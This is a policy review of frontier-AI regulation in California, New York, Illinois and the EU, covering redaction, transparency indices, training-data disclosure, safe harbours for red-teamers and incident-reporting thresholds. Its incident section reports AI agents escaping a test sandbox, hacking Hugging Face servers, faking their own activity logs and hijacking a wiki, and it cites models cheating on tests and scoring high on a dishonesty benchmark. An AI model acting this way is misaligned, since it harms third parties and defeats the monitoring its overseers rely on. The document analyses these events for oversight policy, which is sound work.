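A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These grounds for redaction are easy to defend in principle. A report that showed exactly which questions got past a biological filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop. But the developer first decides what is necessary to redact, and neither California nor New York provides for routine outside review of redactions.

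### What Europe requires, and who sees it

Article 53 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, so some models fall under the heavier European rules but outside the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, warns that such differences over definitions have often delayed legislation, even though they may look small.

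The Act sets general duties, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| Document | Contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
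| Technical documentation | Design, training process, test results, energy use | The AI Office, on request |
| Information for downstream firms | The model's abilities and limits, and how to build it into a product | Companies that use the model in their own systems |
| Summary of training content | A general account of the training data | The public |
| Safety and security framework (under the Code) | How the company assesses systemic risks and decides whether to accept them | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks |
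| Model report (under the Code) | Risk assessments, protections and the case for releasing the model | The AI Office; the same rule applies to a public summary |

Under the Code, developers send their framework and model reports unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Its officials can therefore read passages that developers can black out in the versions they publish in California. But California law requires developers to publish the framework itself. Under the Code, they publish only a summary, and only when it would serve a safety purpose.

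Business customers are entitled to more information under the European rules than under the American statutes. A hospital group building a tool to sort emergency patients, for example, needs to know where the underlying model is unreliable, and the European rules entitle it to that kind of information. Under the American statutes it gets only what the public gets, and the risk summaries cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than medical errors such as missed heart attacks.

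The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the provisions on general-purpose models unchanged, as Heuking (2026) notes. They came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they postpone the obligations for many "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Developers of general-purpose models have had to provide their model documents since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, the deadline is 2 August 2027.

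The delay does affect the hospital group, because the Act classes emergency triage as a high-risk use. The group's own duties as the builder of the tool now start in 2027 or 2028, depending on which part of the Act governs the tool.

### A real release beside the legal list

xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 shows how much these documents can reveal. The company released it four months before SB 53 took effect, but it published the two main documents that the law would later demand, a framework and a model card.

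xAI's framework and model card contained much of what California now requires. The framework set a numerical limit for dishonesty on the MASK test, and the model card reported a result well above that limit, along with xAI's reasons for not being alarmed.

xAI left the limit out of its model card. SB 53 would make that harder, because a large developer must now summarise the steps it took to follow its framework. A statement by xAI that it had complied would have been false, and if it had left the subject out, a regulator could have asked whether the summary was complete.

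Even under SB 53, xAI would not have had to publish such details as who approved the release, whether anyone objected, how many versions of the test staff ran, or whether an outsider could reproduce the score. The company also would not have had to show that MASK was a good test of the danger it was meant to measure. SB 53 might not have covered the model at all, since coverage depends on how much computing power went into training.

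SB 53 would also have allowed the developer to promise only to "consider" dishonesty results before release, in which case the same model card would have shown no breach of the framework.

### Who sets the standard?

That freedom is the main complaint in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group points out that because SB 53 sets no minimum standard, a company could lawfully declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The company could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. Even the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one Governor Newsom had vetoed.

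New York nearly set a minimum. The legislature's original bill would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing any model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law omits both rules.

Supporters reply that a legislature would choose badly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that yearly updates and quarterly filings amount to continuing oversight, whereas a single approval would soon be out of date.

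The MASK case supports AEI's argument about specific tests. It is a reason to keep particular numbers out of a statute, but not a reason to leave out a general standard. Courts apply the standard of reasonable care to technologies that legislators never foresaw. The drawback of a general standard, as Hochul pointed out, is that a company may not know in advance whether it has complied.

### The harms outside the definition

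According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, all three laws focus narrowly on the most severe harms. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* sarcastically describes lawmakers as worried about a "semi-sentient" model that escapes control.

The definition is narrow. The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that gave dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people in separate conversations would probably not qualify. The incident must also involve one of three listed kinds of behaviour. The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and lawful activity by the federal government. In New York and Illinois, a fall in share value does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold. Discrimination, deepfakes and harm to a user's mental health are outside the definition unless they form part of a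 much larger disaster.

Defenders can point out that other laws deal with those harms. California passed separate measures on deepfakes and employment at about the same time, according to R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*. Industry regulators also have relevant expertise, as a hospital regulator knows more about triage than an AI company does. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers should not be expected to do it alone.

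This is a good reason to divide the work, provided that the other regulators do their part and have the information they need. Europe has tried to write rules for both, but it postponed the rules for high-risk uses. A US hospital regulator would also find little about medical errors in a transparency report that meets only the legal minimum. The Massive Data Institute at Georgetown University regards two of California's three main AI disclosure laws as retreats from stricter regulation, and urges legislators to treat them as a starting point.

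### Secrecy and the decisive detail

Critics object to the redaction rules for opposite reasons. R Street, a free-market think tank, warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Advocates of disclosure fear that companies will remove the most important passages. Suppose an invented company, Ostrow, has a filter that blocked 98 of 100 dangerous requests in its chat app but was switched off for business customers. Ostrow might black out the description of where it ran the test, citing cybersecurity. The published figure would still be accurate, but readers could not judge whether the redaction was justified.

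The law provides some protection. Ostrow would have to keep the full version, which an investigator might later obtain, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is illegal even if the rest of the page is redacted. From 2028 the Illinois auditor must also receive unredacted copies of what the company publishes. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found nothing in the Illinois law that gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. Europe's approach seems better here because it protects secrets from competitors without withholding them from the regulator.

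### The cost of three similar laws

R Street also expects heavy compliance burdens, and a company that sells one model nationwide now faces three agencies. Most of the work overlaps, however. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on these laws, thinks a developer already prepared for California and New York will not need to spend significantly more to comply in Illinois for more than a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. OpenAI has endorsed that outcome and, according to MultiState, calls it "reverse federalism". The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reached a similar conclusion about state AI laws in general, though it examined only those enacted from 2023 to 2025.

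The cost also falls on few companies. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish only basic facts about its model, though it must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Only developers above the threshold must produce the full set of documents, and they can presumably afford the lawyers. The remaining duplication is limited to two ownership statements on different cycles, different incident deadlines, and the Illinois audit, which is likely to be the largest new expense.

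Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) highlights provisions that let a company satisfy some state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, these provisions cover only incident reports, so a company that followed a federal standard would still owe both states its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Illinois extends the option to its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

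## How open should frontier research be?

The state laws make developers publish frameworks and transparency reports, but readers usually can't repeat a company's tests from those documents. People who call for "open research" want companies to share more, though they mean different things by the term. Publishing tests for anyone to rerun carries little risk for most subjects. Publishing a method for breaking encryption is riskier, because the company can't take it back.

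Leading developers disclose little even where disclosure seems to carry little risk. They say especially little about their training data, and few promise to protect outsiders who test their models in good faith.

### What a company can open

| What the company opens | Who gains | Main cost | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and results | Other scientists, and defenders who need to fix a weakness | Rivals can copy the work, and attackers can use it | Whether the reasoning holds, and sometimes whether the result repeats |
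| Evaluation code and test questions | Auditors, customers, other developers | Later models may learn the answers, and some questions are dangerous in themselves | Whether the published score is right |
| Descriptions of training data | Writers, artists, people whose personal data a company collected | Copyright lawsuits, and clues for competitors | Which broad kinds of data went in, but rarely whether a particular book did |
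| Model weights | Small companies, academics, anyone who needs to run a model privately | The company can't recall them, and users can strip out safeguards | Almost anything about the model's behaviour, but little about how the company made it |
| Access for outside researchers | Testers, and everyone who relies on their findings | The company has to tell testers from attackers | How the model on sale behaves |

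Publishing a method makes some results easier to verify than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The second targets a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that anyone can check an attack like the first by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers secret keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof helps verify it, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem correctly expresses the claim.

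Open weights allow the freest testing because researchers don't need anyone's permission, but the weights don't show what data the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google eventually signed an industry letter defending them, but Anthropic did not. The government decided against a ban. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a model's weights mostly delays when others get similar capabilities. That delay could still matter to defenders who need time to repair software.

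### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that has scored AI companies since 2023. The California report took its 2024 disclosure figures from the second edition. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of the 100 questions, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

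Seven companies wrote their own disclosure reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's and xAI's, from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

| | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Average of all 13 |
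|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total out of 100 | 95 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 31 | 14 | 41 |
| How the company acquired its data | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 33% | 0% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% | 11% | 26% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 32% |
| Rules for users | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 69% |

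IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and it reported that one of its models cost only $10 million. A developer spending far more to stay ahead of its rivals has more to lose by describing its methods. Wan and colleagues accept that competition and copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but they attribute most of the variation in scores to how much each company cares about transparency.

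Twelve of the 13 companies reported how their models scored on capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat those tests. Only IBM did so for tests of risk. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of that fall may reflect harder questions, because 55 of the 100 were new and only nine stayed the same. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by describing its model's abilities vaguely, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

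But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, even though all six faced the same new questions.

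The index gives companies credit for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. It also reflects its makers' views on what companies should reveal.

### Training data and the xAI lawsuit

California and the European Union now require developers to disclose information about their training data, which companies have resisted more than any other disclosure. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, including many companies too small to fall under SB 53. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets that addresses twelve topics. The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's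 *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

The AI Office's template for the EU's public summary of training content sorts the data by type of source, such as public datasets, licensed material, web pages, users' data and text generated by other models. Developers list the main domains for web pages rather than individual works. A novelist could learn from the summary that a developer had trained on copyrighted books, but probably not whether hers was one of them.

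xAI, which had earned no points on either of the index's training-data categories, sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relies on three amendments to the US Constitution. The First limits the government's power to compel speech. The Fifth forbids it to take private property, which can include trade secrets, without compensation. Under the Fourteenth, a law must be clear enough to follow.

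On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law (AB 2013) while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). Supporters of the law, including the Knight Institute, filed briefs on 22 July (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP, an advocacy group on California's side, expected a decision later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). The appeal appears to be still pending, and developers have to comply in the meantime.

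xAI has a good point about detail. The exact mix of data in a successful model could save a competitor months of experiments. A high-level summary gives away much less, and CAIDP reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of xAI's main rivals, were already working to comply. Secrecy also has a benefit that has nothing to do with competitors, since it makes it harder for copyright owners to sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

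### Protecting outside testers

To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help, and doing so can break the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two promises to researchers who test in good faith. They would not take legal action against them, and they would not suspend their accounts. (A liability safe harbour, by contrast, would protect the developer.)

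The researcher Shayne Longpre said in a talk on the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that companies had already cut off some people's accounts. Longpre added that others may worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

Ostrow, the invented company, had a filter that worked in its chat app but was off for business customers. Under a safe harbour, a researcher with a business account could send the 100 dangerous requests, see that nothing blocked them and publish the finding. Without that protection, Ostrow could close the account after the third request.

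Few developers have made such promises. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. A week later, IBM (2025) issued a safe harbour policy for people looking for security flaws. They must design their tests to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security, so a researcher studying whether a chatbot encourages self-harm might not qualify. In the transparency index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned no points in the category that includes safe harbour policies.

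HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security researchers. A standard text makes adoption easier, but it protects researchers only when a developer adopts it.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour in any of ten state frontier AI bills for people who use AI in security research. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". In response, a cautious developer might block a security consultant hired by a hospital to probe the hospital's own network.

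Developers have a reason to hesitate, because a tester's request for a pathogen recipe looks the same as a criminal's, and a criminal can also claim good faith. Many companies therefore run programmes in which they choose the researchers themselves. The safe harbour proposal argues that these programmes are underfunded, draw on too narrow a group and leave researchers dependent on the company they are supposed to criticise.

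### The case for secrecy

The best argument against full openness is that some findings are dangerous as soon as they are public. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

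The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods without these mathematical weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, even after bringing the work forward by years. An attacker who read the method in a journal could start at once. Anthropic had published its July attacks because they affected no system in use, so its decision to withhold the later findings was consistent.

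Secrecy prevents the public from checking the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to appear both powerful and responsible. US authorities assessed the danger similarly, which makes the assurance more credible, but outside cryptographers can't examine the evidence.

Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose such findings carefully, especially when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and no government can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded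 a company that sells encryption products, an interest the article discloses.

The argument followed reports that the National Security Agency had asked AI companies to pause this research. The agency disputes those reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser approvingly in their statement and announce no pause. The two sides therefore agree on more than the reports suggested. How long the companies should withhold the details, and who should decide, remains open. Their statement gives no date for publication.

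### Giving different people different access

A developer can give each audience as much information as that audience can safely use, rather than publishing everything or nothing. Ostrow could tell the public how many requests its filter blocked and which products use it. It could give vetted researchers the 100 requests and an account for repeating the test, and give a regulator the full internal record. An auditor's confidential access works on the same principle.

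The cryptography findings followed part of this pattern. The public learned that the weaknesses exist and what to do about them, and the government received more information. The joint statement doesn't mention an intermediate group of independent cryptographers, who could test the companies' claims without publishing an attack.

OpenAI applies the idea to its products. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that the company would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users.

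Restricting access only works if the right people get it. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively barred everyone except US nationals from two Anthropic models, and security experts urged it to lift the ban, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). Nationality is a poor test of trustworthiness, and the rule shut out foreign defenders along with any foreign attackers.

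Outsiders also find it hard to judge how companies choose who gets special access. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they grant it and roughly how many people in universities, industry, nonprofits and government have it. A developer could publish those numbers, its criteria and its refusal rate without revealing anything an attacker could use.

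## Who must be told when something goes wrong?

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours when their laws take effect in 2027, and European law requires a report "without undue delay". None of these rules requires the developer to tell the public.

The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. California's emergency-management office said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Most parts of the legal definition require an injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused neither.

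### What counts as an incident

The three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has four alternatives, which Mayer Brown (2025) lists:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
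- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

An event has to fit only one of the four, but it must meet every condition of that one.

| | Deadline | Who receives the report |
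|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (from 2027) | 72 hours | The state's emergency-management agency |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | In California, the police or another suitable authority |
| European Union | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office |

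California requires little detail in these reports. According to the statute's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may add to the report later. Journalists cannot obtain it through a public-records request, but officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

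The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that overlooks an incident, or sees it without recognising it as one, has therefore not missed the deadline.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible remedies, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

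That definition is broader than the American one because it can cover an ordinary malfunction that hurts one person. Suppose a hospital group's tool for sorting emergency patients sends a heart patient home and the patient dies. California would receive no report, since nobody stole or lost control of the model. In Europe, Article 73 would require the company that built the tool to tell a national market surveillance authority. DLA Piper (2025) describes this as the main reporting duty for providers of AI systems, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules that include it.

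### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, played a smaller part.

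The internal dates below come from Axios and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents going online without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent it cannot identify | The public; Hugging Face also reports it to law enforcement |
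| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Hugging Face and the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds seven points to its notice, alongside a 23-page report by Hugging Face | The public |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general demand that OpenAI preserve its records | OpenAI and the public |
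| 10 August | California's emergency office tells legislators that the law did not require a report | The legislature |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish a separate one | The public |

OpenAI told the public two days after its security team detected the activity. Of the state deadlines, only the 24-hour one would have required faster disclosure. OpenAI's notice of 21 July 2026 contained far more information than California's form requires. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had also told law enforcement and other authorities.

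OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Almost eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the public notice, and the company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. If a 72-hour reporting rule had covered the 27 June alert, a report would have been due on 30 June, more than a week before the models got into Hugging Face. Nobody can know whether officials would have acted on that report.

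OpenAI also chose when to release the details. Three days after the first notice, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, so the public had at least one account that did not depend on OpenAI.

The attorneys general relied on older laws, arguing in their letter that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to City & State Pennsylvania's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack*. They told the company to stop similar tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The signatories, listed in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, included Texas, Florida and Utah, but none of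 the three states with a frontier AI law. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and California's attorney general sued the company in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Comparing the facts with the four alternatives shows why he could say this and where an opponent could disagree.

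The first alternative does not apply, because it requires both an incident involving a model's weights and an injury. OpenAI's models took data and credentials from another company, but nobody is known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, and nobody was injured.

The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The break-in resembled one of the listed kinds, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the known losses were far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

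Loss of control, the third alternative, is the most natural description of what happened, but it requires death or bodily injury, and neither occurred. Late amendments to the bill added that condition, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and without it OpenAI would probably have had to report.

The fourth alternative requires no injury and is much harder to rule out. It sets three conditions:

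1. *The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.* In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes this condition easier to meet.
2. *The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it.* KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking in a closed setting, and as far as they knew it had not planned for an attack on a real company.
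3. *The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a hack with limited losses and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties. OpenAI's later description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world weakens that argument somewhat.

California's position was therefore well supported on the first three alternatives and debatable on the fourth. Snow also spoke 16 days before the best evidence of deception came out. The office later defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

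That is reasonable as a general principle, but Arnold and Llerena criticise the fourth alternative as circular. A developer has to work out whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it knows whether to file a report, but officials want reports so they can investigate those same questions.

### Did European law require a report?

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules because the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents.

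The second view is more persuasive on these facts, because OpenAI found that Sol agents had themselves copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. But Sol's involvement was a coincidence, and the argument would fail if the unreleased model had acted alone. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) similarly conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

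Another incident shows how uncertain the European reporting threshold is. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and generated about 18,000 posts there in two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters reporting that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither of the Code's deadlines clearly applied.

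TNW reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the incident. A late filing might explain why the two accounts conflict. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed nothing about a third incident, in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. The researchers who found that incident believe the agents tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI says it could not confirm this.

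### Proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, because the government will hear about a mass-casualty event anyway. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Under their proposal, agencies could adjust the list of reportable events as the technology changes and investigate when a short report leaves questions unanswered.

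In the Hugging Face case, outsiders did not know for weeks how well OpenAI had secured its test environment, how long it took to notice the breach, or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A report under California law would not have had to include any of this information.

OpenAI asked for a stronger law on 21 August, a year after lobbying against SB 53. It wants California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wants tougher cybersecurity requirements throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an objection from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. He warns that the cost of the staff, software and computing power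 needed for monitoring could become a regulatory "moat" that protects established companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025 against state rules for small firms.

The objection is serious when applied to compulsory monitoring but much weaker against a wider duty to report, because describing an incident costs little once a company has found it. Legislators could also limit the expensive duties to large developers, as SB 53 already does for safety frameworks. Kimura accepts that OpenAI's proposals might be both commercially convenient and necessary.

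State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had urged Newsom to reject that bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. California lawmakers have since decided to revisit the law, less than a year after it took effect, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

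### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The best-known system for collecting reports of near misses is American aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who strays too close to another aircraft, for example, can send it a confidential report. NASA's analysts remove names, look for patterns and warn the authorities about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system but does not learn who wrote a report. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the agency generally will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence.

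Frontier AI developers currently have an incentive not to report incidents. OpenAI published its account of an incident and received a letter from 15 attorneys general, a subpoena and a lawsuit. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the following weeks. A developer that kept quiet about a similar incident would have avoided the legal consequences OpenAI faced. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies submit some reports anonymously and in aggregate, so that they are not punished for finding problems.

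Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, though. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an official could often guess which one had written a report. It is also easier to justify protecting a pilot from penalties for an honest mistake than protecting a company that ignored warnings for weeks.

Too many reports could also be a problem. Aviation can define a near miss partly by the distance between two aircraft, but AI has no comparable measure. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the evaluator METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, the office receiving the reports, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, could overlook serious warnings among thousands of trivial ones.

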